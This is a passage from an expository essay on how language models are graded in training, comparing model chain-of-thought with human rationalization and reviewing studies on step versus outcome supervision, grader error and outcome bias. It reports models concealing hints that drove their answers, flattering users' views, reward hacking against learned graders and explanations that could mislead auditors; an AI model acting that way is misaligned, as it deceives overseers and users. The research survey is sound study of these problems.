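A bonus of 0.1 can be detected after 800 answers of each kind. A bonus of 0.01, which nobody reading a few dozen scores would notice, requires 80,000 of each kind. Together, those make up about 3 per cent of the 5.3 million graded answers in the DeepSeek-R1 run. Reinforcement learning does not carry out this test, and it can pick up a preference only if some attempts at a question show the favoured trait and others don't. The figures therefore roughly indicate how much information the scores contain, but they don't predict when a model will learn the preference.

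The same arithmetic applies to changing graders. If 100 graders have independent preferences with a standard deviation of 0.1, their average preference will typically be about 0.01. Averaging doesn't remove preferences the graders share. Most of the people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were strangers, and they still tended to prefer the model that took their side. Language models used as graders may have even more in common, because their developers train them on much of the same text.

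Developers could also choose graders who disagree with one another. Green and colleagues (2000), in *Coping with accountability cross-pressures*, studied people who had to answer to audiences with conflicting demands. They distinguished low-effort evasion, such as handing the decision to someone else or putting it off, from an effortful search for a complex compromise. Training may reward a compromise that takes less effort. If two graders want opposite conclusions, and each deducts the square of an answer's distance from their own position, the midpoint always gets the highest total, whether or not it is correct.

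Developers can't hide the audience's views from a model in conversation, because users state them. For example, a user who writes that her brother was wrong to skip the wedding has told the model what she hopes to hear. Developers can withhold that opinion from the grader, or train the model to give the same answer whichever side the user takes. But training for the same answer would also discourage the model from changing its answer when the user offers real evidence, as many of the objections in *SycEval* did.

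Hiding the grader's preferences matters less when they are worth learning. If a program checks whether a fraction's numerator is 14, a model that discovers this still has to get the algebra right or find a way around the program. Developers have no such program for wedding advice, an essay or a ceasefire forecast that nobody can check until July, so the model will learn the tastes of whoever does the grading.

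## Are a model's stated reasons like human rationalizations?

Process accountability can improve a judgment only if the reasons a person gives have some connection with how she judges. Suppose the intelligence analyst hears her supervisor say that the ceasefire has about a 70 per cent chance of collapsing. She adopts his figure without noticing, then writes a memo that supports it with troop movements and each side's finances. He can mark the memo strictly, but his comments will not address what produced the forecast. The memo is a rationalization because its reasons came after the judgment and did not produce it.

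If an analyst's memo reports how she reached a figure, her reviewer can correct her method. If it doesn't, having to write the memo may still stop her from submitting a figure she can't support. A grader who scores a model's chain of thought also relies on the text to report how the model reached its answer, or on the writing to keep the model from giving answers it can't support. Both connections can be missing even when no grader has put pressure on the reasoning.

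### Explaining a choice by the wrong cause

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In one study, interviewers posing as consumer researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position could have mattered, almost everyone denied it.

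An experiment from 1931 resembles the tests researchers now run on language models. The psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together, although nobody could reach one cord while holding the other. When people got stuck, he walked past and set one cord swinging as if by accident. They then tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum, typically within 45 seconds. Slightly less than a third mentioned his hint, even under persistent questioning. Some participants had earlier seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which was a useless hint. All of them said that the useless hint had helped and the real one had not.

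According to Nisbett and Wilson, people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly cause a choice like theirs, not by looking back at what happened in their minds. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read the file of an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. They varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Readers rated her on four qualities, then said how much each fact had influenced each rating. Outsiders who never saw the file guessed how much such facts would influence their own ratings. In the table, a correlation of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means none.

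| Rating | Readers' reports and the real effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |
| Sympathy for clients | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |

Readers described the influences on their intelligence ratings very accurately, but so did the outsiders, whose guesses correlated .98 with the real effects. It is common knowledge that excellent academic results suggest intelligence, so the outsiders could guess well. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter test, under which a report counts as self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

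The evidence has weaknesses. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Each correlation in the table is based on only five facts, and a later reanalysis of the same study found evidence that readers did have some access to their own mental processes. According to *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), sceptics who cite the stocking experiment are wrong about what introspection is supposed to observe. For example, a shopper might report correctly that one pair felt softer without knowing that its position made it feel that way. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that people might do better if someone coached and interrupted them while they were making a judgment.

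The stocking study shows that position influenced some shoppers, but not which ones. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment that could detect mistaken explanations from individuals. The experimenter showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to pick the more attractive one. After some choices, he handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it. On three of the 15 pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

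Participants noticed the swapped face immediately in 13 per cent of 354 trials, and in at most 26 per cent counting everything they said afterwards. Most went on to explain a choice they had not made. Some praised a feature that only the substituted face had. A few mentioned a feature of the face they had chosen, such as a smile, while holding a picture of a solemn woman. Independent raters found the reasons for swapped and unswapped faces equally detailed, emotional and certain. Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84 per cent believed they would have noticed such a swap.

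Choosing between strangers' faces matters little, and Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most people would notice the swapped photos if told to look for a swap. But their result is a problem for a supervisor who has only a memo to go on. If rationalizations are as detailed and confident as honest reports, the supervisor cannot tell them apart by reading more carefully.

### What giving reasons is for

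If people so easily give reasons that were not the cause, giving reasons may serve some other purpose. Mercier and Sperber's *Why do humans reason?* (2011) argues that reasoning evolved mainly to produce and evaluate arguments. They think people are aware of the conclusions they reach but never of the inferences that produce them, and that the steps of an argument need not match the steps that caused the belief. They accept that people sometimes form a belief by reflecting on reasons for it.

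Mercier and Sperber (2019) argue in *Précis of The Enigma of Reason* that reasons also serve to protect a person's reputation by justifying what she did. They describe people as lazy and biased when producing reasons, but demanding and fairly impartial when judging other people's. A speaker can start with a weak reason because a sceptical listener will make her find a better one. On this account, the analyst who picked up her figure over coffee may be unable to say where it came from, but a supervisor who keeps asking for evidence can still find out whether anything supports it.

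Cushman (2020) argues in *Rationalization is rational* that people also learn from the reasons they invent. Instinct, habit and social norms often lead people to act well without any belief behind the action. For example, an infant who crawls to a ledge pulls back by instinct. She may then conclude that she pulled back because she believed heights were dangerous. Cushman calls this kind of explanation a useful fiction, because it is wrong about why she acted but gives her a true belief she can use elsewhere.

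Altay and Mercier (2020), in *Rationalizations primarily serve reputation management, not decision making*, reply that the evidence does not show that rationalizations lead to better decisions. They think rationalizations affect behaviour because other people hold us to them. If they are right, a person's invented reasons affect her later behaviour only when someone else remembers them.

### Planting a hint and reading the reasoning

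Faithful reasoning reports what actually determined the answer. Researchers cannot simply read this off a model's weights, so they plant a cause themselves, as Maier did. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They then ask again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the answer switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning acknowledges it:

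faithfulness rate = cases where the reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ cases where the hint changed the answer.

In one early test, from 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the correct answer was always (A), a cue irrelevant to the content of the questions. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarizes their findings as showing that models can use a chain of thought to rationalize answers that came from superficial cues.

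Those models were not trained to reason at length before answering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models that were, and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often failed to mention what had driven their answers. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), faithfulness was as low as 25 per cent for some types of hint.

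*Why Models Know But Don't Say* studied 12 open-weight models in 10,506 cases where a misleading hint had influenced the answer. It compared the thinking that a model writes first with the answer it then presents to the user.

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking only | 55.4% |
| Thinking and answer | 32.3% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The thinking left out the hint in about 12 per cent of cases, and the answer in about 67 per cent. Some models show a much wider gap. In *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, acknowledged hints in its thinking in 93 per cent of cases and in its answers in none. The analyst's equivalent would be to record the remark over coffee in her notebook but leave it out of her memo.

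These rates do not show that reasoning has become more faithful since 2025, because the models, the hints and the scoring all differed. Scoring alone can make a large difference. In *Lie to Me*, one method rated 69.7 per cent of cases as faithful, and another rated 82.6 per cent of the same cases as faithful. The gap was widest, at 43 percentage points, for hints that invited the model to agree with the user. It is harder to judge whether a model has admitted relying on a hint than whether it has mentioned one. For example, a model might write that the professor favours C, say it will work the problem out independently, and then arrive at C.

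People can also report influences that did not affect them. In another study, Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later asked them to name a detergent, among other things. The pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected words, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 per cent. Asked to explain their answers, students almost never mentioned the pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it. When the researchers asked directly about the pairs, about a third of students said they had probably had an effect. But for some words, many more students reported an influence than the pairs could have affected. A model that mentioned every hint it saw would likewise score 100 per cent on faithfulness, even if it had no insight into what determined its answers.

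### Unfaithful reasoning without a planted hint

Hint tests can only detect causes that researchers thought to plant. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions. In one test, they asked models whether one thing was greater than another, then asked again with the two reversed. In rare cases, models answered yes both times and gave plausible reasons for each answer.

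They also looked for clearly illogical steps that models had presented as sound in solutions to difficult mathematics problems. People confirmed such steps in 13 of 69 solutions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in 5 of 114 when the same model could think at length first, and in 2 of 172 by DeepSeek-R1.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested models' explanations by changing details of a conversation and checking whether the behaviour changed as the explanation implied. One model attributed its choice of the television show *Phineas and Ferb* to the show being a big hit, much as the students had said that Tide was the best-known detergent. The paper also found reasoning that gave no false cause but left out important parts of the decision, so a reader could not have predicted what the model did. A grader who looks only for false or illogical steps would not mark down such an omission.

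### How people and models compare

| | A person's stated reasons | A model's chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Do the reasons help produce the answer? | Sometimes, if she works them out before deciding | They are always an input, but may make no difference |
| Do they come before the answer forms? | Often after | Written before, but the answer may have formed earlier |
| Could the speaker know better? | Often no better than an outsider could guess | Sometimes, since thinking can include causes that the answer omits |
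| Can outsiders check by intervening? | Mostly by comparing groups | Yes, by editing the text and rerunning the model |

A model's reasoning is always an input to its answer, because the model continues from that text. The analyst's memo may not be an input to her forecast. But the model's reasoning may still have no effect on the answer. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* describes 2023 experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or inserted errors into it, and the models could still reach the correct answer.

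The algebra problem shows how to interpret such a test. Suppose a developer changes the fourth line of the correct solution to 5x = 6x − 7 and lets the model continue. If the model concludes that x = 7, the answer depended on that line. If it still concludes that x = 14, either the answer did not depend on that line or the model corrected the error. If the model writes "that should be 14", its reasoning is still a fair account of the answer. If the text contains no correction, the answer came from something that is not in the text.

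Reasoning can also be true but have no effect on the answer. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) tested models on questions that lacked a necessary fact, like asking how long a journey takes without giving the distance. Most of the reasoning models noted early on that a question might have no solution, but they seldom declined to answer. A grader that checks each step would rightly approve that observation, even though it seldom changed what the model did.

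Timing raises a similar problem, because a model that writes its reasoning first may already have settled on its answer. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) gave four models sources to evaluate, some with impossible statistics. The models responded to how scientific the method sounded and ignored whether the numbers could be right. With reasoning on or off, every model's scores for impossible and valid statistics differed by no more than 0.03 on the study's main measure. The flaw was present before the reasoning began, and the reasoning did not correct it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* also cites a 2026 study that examined models' internal activity and found that some settled on an answer early, then wrote more reasoning for show.

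When people give a false reason for what they did, it is hard to tell whether they could have known the real one. A shopper who denies that an item's position affected her choice may be unaware of the effect or embarrassed by it, and her answer is the same either way. With models, researchers can also read the thinking, which often contains the cause that the answer omits.

Arcuschin and colleagues asked models to review their own flawed solutions in a fresh conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified a clearly illogical step in all 13 of its flawed solutions, which the researchers took as a sign that the strongest models are aware of making such errors. But it also flagged a step in 40 of its other 56 solutions. A reviewer that objects to most solutions will catch most errors, so this is weak evidence that the model was aware of the errors when it made them. DeepSeek-R1's results are more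 convincing, since it caught both of its flawed solutions and flagged only 34 of the other 170, but two cases are very few. Under Nisbett and Wilson's stricter test, which would also suit models, a model's account of its own behaviour would count as self-knowledge only if it predicted that behaviour better than another model could from the same transcript.

A chain of thought's clearest advantage over a person's explanation is that outsiders can check it more easily. To find out whether the remark over coffee influenced the analyst, her supervisor would have to erase her memory of it and ask her again. A developer can delete the remark from the prompt and run the model again. Across 100 runs with the remark and 100 without, a difference of about 14 percentage points or more in how often the model gives a particular answer would be unlikely to arise by chance. Developers can also edit any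 line of the reasoning, which nobody can do to a person's thoughts. But they still have to guess which details to change, and looking inside the model may not help. In *Would this change your answer?*, tools that read a model's internal workings did no better at checking explanations than reading the transcript alone.

In other ways, human testimony is better evidence. Colleagues may quote a person's justification back to her a month later, and if Altay and Mercier are right, this is how rationalizations come to influence behaviour. A model usually begins each conversation with no record of the reasons it gave in the last one, so giving a reason does not commit it to anything. Outsiders also have years of experience with what influences people, which is why they could guess so well what had influenced ratings of intelligence. They have much less experience with models, and few readers would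 suspect that a model's answer depended on the order of the options.

### What can step grading still achieve?

Step grading can work much as its advocates hope when the model's answer depends on its written reasoning. In a long calculation that a model cannot complete in one go, each line supplies a number that the next line needs, so rewarding sound lines trains the process that produces the answer. Before adopting step scores, developers can test whether a task is like this by cutting the reasoning short and measuring how far accuracy falls.

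When the answer forms before the reasoning, step scores mainly train the model to write better explanations. These can still help a grader judge the answer. As Mercier and Sperber point out, a listener can evaluate an argument on its merits without trusting the person who offers it. A valid derivation shows that x = 14 even if the model guessed 14 first. A memo that puts the chance of a ceasefire at 70 per cent cannot show that the forecast is right, because an analyst with the same evidence could write an equally careful memo for 50 per cent.

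Arcuschin and colleagues consider chains of thought more useful for flagging bad outputs than for certifying good ones. Suppose that 30 of a model's 100 answers are wrong, and that a grader finds bad steps in the reasoning behind 15 of the wrong answers and 4 of the right ones. Of the answers with bad steps, 79 per cent are wrong (15 of 19). Of the answers whose steps all look sound, 19 per cent are still wrong (15 of 81), which is not much better than the overall error rate of 30 per cent. Step scores are therefore a stronger reason to withhold reward from a badly argued answer than to reward a well-argued one.

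Developers could also give credit only to steps that affect the answer, which they could identify by changing each step and rerunning the model. This would stop a model from earning reward for true remarks that it then ignores. But if two steps each support the answer on their own, changing either one would have no effect, and both would look useless. The method also takes so much computation that developers could check only a small sample of steps. Rerunning a five-step solution 100 times for each step takes 500 extra runs per solution, which adds up to about 2.7 billion for a training run as long as DeepSeek-R1's.

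## Can graders recognise good reasoning?

Even when a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, step scores help only if the grader can tell a good step from a bad one. An algebra teacher can, because each line either follows from the one above or doesn't. The intelligence analyst's supervisor may not be able to, because nobody has established which way of weighing troop movements against peace talks best predicts ceasefires.

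Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, stated this as a general condition on management. An organization can measure only what its workers do or what results they get, and judging what they do requires a supervisor who understands how it leads to good results. Someone who understands a tin-can factory can tell from watching the workers and machines that it is making proper cans, without inspecting the cans. No rules can guarantee that a fashion boutique's buyer will succeed, but her manager can see how many of her dresses sell and how far the shop has to mark down the rest. The Apollo programme could have used either method, because engineers could specify every step of a moon landing and everyone would know whether the capsule returned. It monitored every step because a single failure would have been too damaging. A corporate research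 laboratory can use neither method, because no rules lead reliably to discoveries and the value of a discovery may not be clear for fifty years.

| | Results are measurable | Results are not measurable |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor understands the process | Judge conduct or results (Apollo programme) | Judge conduct (tin-can factory) |
| Supervisor does not understand it | Judge results (fashion boutique) | Choose people who share the organization's values (research laboratory) |

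AI researchers first compared step and outcome supervision on school mathematics. A grader can check both the steps and the outcome in school mathematics, as in the Apollo programme.

### School word problems

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind study, compared two ways of supervising a model. For outcome supervision, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers retrained it on those that reached the right answer. For process supervision, they trained it to imitate solutions that people had written. Some versions also had a grader, a second model that helped to pick the best of 96 attempts. People then checked 200 solutions with correct answers from each version for mistakes in the reasoning.

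| How the researchers trained the system | Wrong answers | Right answers with a mistake in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Results only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written steps | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Results, plus a grader trained on results | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written steps, plus a grader trained on results | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written steps, plus a grader trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

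The two methods produced about the same number of right answers, but the model trained on results reached more of them by faulty reasoning. One problem was to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the correct answer, 12.

The grader trained only on results was almost as good at screening out faulty reasoning as the one trained on step labels. Its scores agreed with people's step labels 85 per cent of the time, but with the results it was trained on only 77 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a grader than working out the answer. They warn that the finding may hold only in mathematics, where wrong reasoning rarely leads to a right answer. In other fields a system can get better results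 by behaving badly, for example by manipulating its users into reporting that they are satisfied.

Even on these problems, human graders often disagreed. Two people checked each solution against a reference solution. For the model trained only on results, both found a mistake in about 8 per cent of solutions and at least one did in about 32 per cent, so they disagreed on roughly a quarter. For the last system in the table, both found a mistake in 0.5 per cent and at least one did in 6.5 per cent. Its average of 3.5 per cent therefore comes mostly from solutions that only one grader faulted.

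### Competition problems

Lightman and colleagues used harder problems and a stronger model, GPT-4. They kept the model fixed and compared graders by how often each picked a correct solution from up to 1,860 attempts at each of 500 problems. The grader trained on step labels did so for 78.2 per cent of the problems. The grader trained on final answers had about ten times as much training data but did only slightly better than taking the most common answer. On 234 newer exam questions in physics, chemistry and mathematics, the step grader scored 72.9 per cent, the answer grader 63.8 per cent and the most common answer 61.3 per cent.

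The two graders had learned from different solutions, which made the comparison unfair. The researchers therefore trained smaller graders on identical solutions, using the large step grader instead of humans to label them. Graders trained on step labels did better at every quantity of data. Lightman and colleagues think this also explains why Uesato's team found so little difference in final answers, because a few step labels do about as well as many checked answers but outperform them as the number of step labels grows. Uesato's team had step labels for 1,560 solutions, and Lightman's had them for 75,000.

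To qualify, labellers had to agree with the researchers at least 75 per cent of the time on 30 test problems, and the researchers later removed those whose work got worse. In an early phase, labellers approved one step at a time and the model continued from there. Many solutions became a series of reasonable remarks that made very slow progress, so the researchers had people label whole solutions instead. People could more easily recognise that a step was sound than that it brought the solution closer.

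The trained grader also missed some errors. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The model counted five successful exchanges out of 30, one for each colour, and answered 1/6. But after Alice's move, Bob has two balls of the colour she sent, and returning either one works, so the answer is 1/3. The grader accepted the faulty step, as a hurried person might.

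Lightman and colleagues described their result as a negative alignment tax, because the method they considered safer also performed better. They did not know whether that would hold outside mathematics.

### Why DeepSeek did without step rewards

The DeepSeek-R1 paper lists step rewards among the methods that did not work, for three reasons. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is right, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling is difficult to scale up. A learned grader also invites reward hacking. In the paper's experiments, process reward models were useful for ranking finished answers but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

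Building a good step grader is also difficult. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad, 2026) cites 2025 work by Zhang and colleagues showing that the way training data is generated and the quality of its labels can distort conclusions about how good the reasoning is. One easy way to label a step is to check whether solutions that continue from it succeed, but such labels are based on results rather than knowledge of the process.

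In tests reported in *VeriGate* in May 2026, step graders' scores separated correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well on a standard set of competition problems. But many correct solutions to olympiad problems got low scores, and this happened even more on another hard collection.

Outcome rewards also have a weakness on hard problems, because when a model fails every attempt, all the attempts get the same reward and the model learns nothing. One small model failed every attempt on 46 per cent of the standard problems and 83 per cent of those in the hardest collection. One pass of training on checked answers lowered these figures only to 40 and 78 per cent.

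The researchers used step scores only for problems where every attempt had failed, and used an answer-checking program for the rest. Average accuracy on six tests rose by about 20 per cent for the small model and 12 per cent for a larger one. But the models learned from the standard problems, where step scores are most reliable. A developer who used step scores on problems at the edge of a model's ability would be relying on them where they are least accurate.

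### False alarms in long solutions

Suppose a grader never misses a mistake but wrongly flags 2 per cent of sound steps, independently of one another. The chance that it flags at least one step in a flawless solution of *n* steps is

1 − 0.98ⁿ.

If a grader wrongly flags 2 per cent of sound steps, independently of one another, and rejects any solution with a flagged step, it will reject about 10 per cent of flawless five-step algebra solutions, 64 per cent of those with 50 steps and 98 per cent of those with 200. To pass 95 per cent of flawless 50-step solutions, it could wrongly flag only about one sound step in 1,000.

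The harm depends on how developers combine the step scores. If a single flagged step denies a solution its reward, most flawless 50-step solutions get no reward. If half of all solutions contain a mistake, about 39 per cent of the flagged ones are flawless. Training would then favour short solutions, and a model could improve its chances by packing several inferences into one step, making that step harder to check. Lightman and colleagues noticed a slight bias against longer solutions when they multiplied the step probabilities. The bias had little effect on their results because their labellers marked only about 11 steps per solution on average.

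Scoring the share of sound steps avoids this problem, but it gives 0.98 both to a flawless 50-step solution with one step wrongly flagged and to a 50-step solution with one fatal mistake.

In practice, a grader's errors are unlikely to be independent. A grader who distrusts an unfamiliar method may flag every step that uses it. Fewer flawless solutions would then lose reward than the formula suggests, but they would be the unusual ones, so training would steer the model back towards methods the grader knows.

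### Fields without agreed steps

Outside mathematics, even experts with plenty of time can struggle to judge reasoning. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) collected solutions in medicine, law, science, programming and Lojban, an artificial language with a formal grammar, and asked experts to find the errors.

The medical set had 319 five-option exam questions. The researchers chose mostly questions that a version of GPT-4 had got wrong, so it was right only 20 per cent of the time. Two clinicians answered each question after reading the model's reasoning. They could search the internet and spent a median of 29 minutes per question. Each clinician matched the official answer between 51 and 59 per cent of the time, and on 97 questions neither clinician matched it.

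The model's reasoning seems to have persuaded many of the clinicians. One clinician reviewed every question, and a group of others shared the second reviews. The group agreed with the model on about 54 per cent of the questions, so on at least a third they endorsed an answer that the official key counts as wrong. After the first 149 questions, the researchers warned the clinicians that the model did poorly on this set. The clinician who reviewed every question then agreed with the model less often (58 per cent, down from 69) and matched the official answer more often (58 per cent, up from 46). The warning made no measurable difference to the others.

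These figures probably understate what clinicians can do. Choosing questions that a model got wrong also favours misleading questions and questions with wrong official answers. Most of the clinicians had also trained for British practice, but the exam was American.

In another part of the study, experts judged arguments sentence by sentence. Older models had written these arguments, half of which supported the wrong answer.

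| Field | Sentences | Judged flawed | Only one reviewer objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract law | 268 | 39% | 17% |
| Evidence law | 254 | 36% | 23% |
| Surgery | 2,383 | 25% | 20% |
| Lojban | 1,938 | 57% | 16% |

In surgery and Lojban, two reviewers checked each sentence, and it counted as flawed if both objected. Only one reviewer objected to 44 per cent of the surgery sentences that received any objection. In Lojban, where a grammar settles many questions, the figure was 22 per cent. But the Lojban experts argued about the rules, and one of them rejected both answers to 18 of the 48 questions. The law questions had three reviewers, and two had to object for a sentence to count as flawed, so the law figures are not directly comparable.

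Programmers agreed more about whether code worked. For all but 32 of about 650 problems, two programmers agreed with each other and with the researchers' record. A grader who checked only the verdict would have rewarded all 648 explanations that reached the correct verdict on a program, but the programmers found problems in 323 of them.

Recchia and colleagues also tested AI graders, whose performance varied widely. On some tasks, experts beat the best model. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the ranking may have changed, but the 2026 tests on sources with impossible statistics showed that the weakness remains.

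### An auditor without the project's context

The clinicians had the whole question in front of them, but an auditor who checks one step of a long project sees much less. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Byrnes argues that this prevents her from rewarding the right step. Suppose an AI is designing an aeroplane and proposes to email the bolt supplier to ask at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. The proposal may be excellent, but to know that, the auditor would have to understand the design so far, as well as aerospace engineering and metallurgy.

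The audit has to single out the useful proposal from perhaps a thousand that look similar, so recognising it as sensible isn't enough. If the auditor always approves the useful one and mistakenly approves 1 per cent of the others, she approves about 11 proposals out of 1,000. An AI that picks any of those 11 makes progress about one time in 11. Lightman's labellers had a milder version of this problem when they kept approving steps that led nowhere.

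Proposals to gather information, like the one to buy the laser safety standard, are especially hard to judge. An auditor can ask whether she would be uncertain herself, but her uncertainty may differ from the AI's because she has spent less time than it has on the project and more on this step.

Like the MONA researchers, Byrnes uses AlphaGo to argue that good moves are lost when nobody can explain them in advance. By Ouchi's criteria, Go is in the same category as the boutique, since everyone can see who won but nobody can write down what it takes to win. Chip design is similar because, as Uesato and colleagues point out, a program can measure a layout's power consumption and area, but judging the designer's steps takes detailed expert knowledge.

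Byrnes and Lightman are compatible, because a labeller grading a competition problem has the whole context on one page, and Byrnes expected a high alignment tax only for much more capable systems.

### Longer audits, AI critics and smaller tasks

One reply is to audit fewer steps more thoroughly. If auditors check one step in 1,000 and spend ten hours on each, they spend 36 seconds per step, averaged over all steps. Byrnes accepts that long audits with AI assistance would reduce the problem, but doubts that they would remove it. In the extreme case, the auditor would have to redo much of the project to learn what the AI had learned. The AI could explain its reasons to her, but since its explanations affect its score, Byrnes expects them to grow more elaborate and eventually to mislead her wherever she can't check them.

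Another response is to give the auditor a critic, an AI model that points out flaws. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which people reviewing summaries found about 50 per cent more flaws when they could read a model's critique. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. Judges have usually reached the right answer more often this way than when they heard a single model argue for a randomly assigned side.

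Recchia and colleagues caution that most of the tasks behind this evidence were much easier than those people will need help with, and that most of the tests checked only whether the judge reached the right verdict, not whether the judge found the real flaw. Debate might also reward a form of justifiability bias. A model asked to predict the next word of a document may rely on patterns it can't put into words. If a less likely word is easier to argue for, debate training could teach the model to choose it.

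Ought proposes breaking the reasoning into parts, which helps when the auditor can judge each part separately. But the value of the question about bolts depends on the rest of the aeroplane, much as the value of a blue phone in de Langhe's harder task depended on its shape and buttons. Dividing the work also doesn't make experts agree when they lack a shared standard. The surgical reviewers disagreed even when they judged single sentences.

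Developers can also change the model instead of helping the grader. Recchia and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a model to write solutions that a weaker model could check. Its solutions to school mathematics problems became easier to follow but somewhat less accurate.

For some work, as in Ouchi's research laboratory, nobody will still be able to judge either the steps or the results in time. Ouchi argued that an organization can tolerate not knowing how well its people perform only if they already share its goals. Laboratories therefore recruit people whose long professional training has taught them the right values, and reinforce those values through seminars and professional meetings.

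Byrnes favours something similar for AI. He wants developers to shape an AI's goals directly, which he thinks will require some ability to read its internal workings. He doesn't think process supervision makes that any easier.

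## Does knowing the result distort how reasoning steps are judged?

A grader who can't tell good reasoning from bad may judge it by the result. The intelligence analyst's supervisor can wait until July and see whether the ceasefire collapsed. If it did, the same memo will probably look better to him than it did in January. He may have learned something about her reasoning, or he may be giving her credit for luck.

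Psychologists distinguish outcome bias from hindsight bias. Outcome bias is giving a decision's result more weight in judging the decision's quality than it deserves as evidence. Hindsight bias is overestimating, after learning the result, how predictable it was. The supervisor shows outcome bias if he thinks the memo is better argued because the ceasefire collapsed, and hindsight bias if he now believes that anyone could have seen the collapse coming.

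### Rating a decision after seeing how it turned out

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to judge medical decisions. In one case, chest pain has forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The students rated the quality of the thinking behind this decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

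Each student saw both versions, spaced apart among 15 cases. Across seven such pairs, success raised the rating by 0.70 points on average. Many students said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably reduced the difference.

The researchers asked the last eight students whether the outcome should count. Seven said no, but as a group they still gave higher ratings after successes. All four students who believed they had ignored the outcome did the same.

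A student might reasonably suspect that a physician whose patient died had missed something. To rule out that explanation, Baron and Hershey had other students judge gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel, where the result has no bearing on how well the gambler thought. A man could take $200 or an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the choice to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. When he took the $200, they rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300.

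In another experiment, luck affected opinions of a decision maker more than evidence about that person's judgment did. Each student imagined a classmate choosing which decks to draw cards from, with a red card winning them both $20. The classmate drew first from a deck with an unknown share of red cards, then switched to an ordinary deck. Switching makes more sense after a loss than after a win, because drawing a red card suggests that the unknown deck has many. About half the students did not change their minds about letting the classmate choose for them again. Of those who did, 13 out of 14 became more willing after two wins, and 12 out of 15 became less willing after two losses.

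Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a gap of 1.1 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision himself, the gap was 0.77 standard deviations.

Unlike the students in 1988, most of these people thought the outcome should count, so many of them were rating as they believed they should. Only 44 said it should not, and their ratings still differed by 0.64 standard deviations between success and failure. Neither study included a group that heard no result, so they can't show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

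The bias also appears when people pay to act on their judgments. In Brownback and Kuhn's *Understanding Outcome Bias* (2019), students played a game in pairs. One player won $6 if a die landed on one of her winning numbers. She started with one number, and her partner could buy her up to four more at 50 cents each. She saw how many he had bought, and could then pay to reduce his earnings by up to $4. Each number he bought lowered this punishment by $0.36 on average, and a lucky roll lowered it by $0.67, almost as much as buying two more numbers.

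Online participants with no stake in the game were just as biased, relative to the weight they gave the partner's purchases. Another online group guessed how many numbers a partner usually bought. Although they knew what he had bought in one round, they guessed higher if that round's roll had been lucky, so they seem to have taken luck as a sign of character.

### Making the past look predictable

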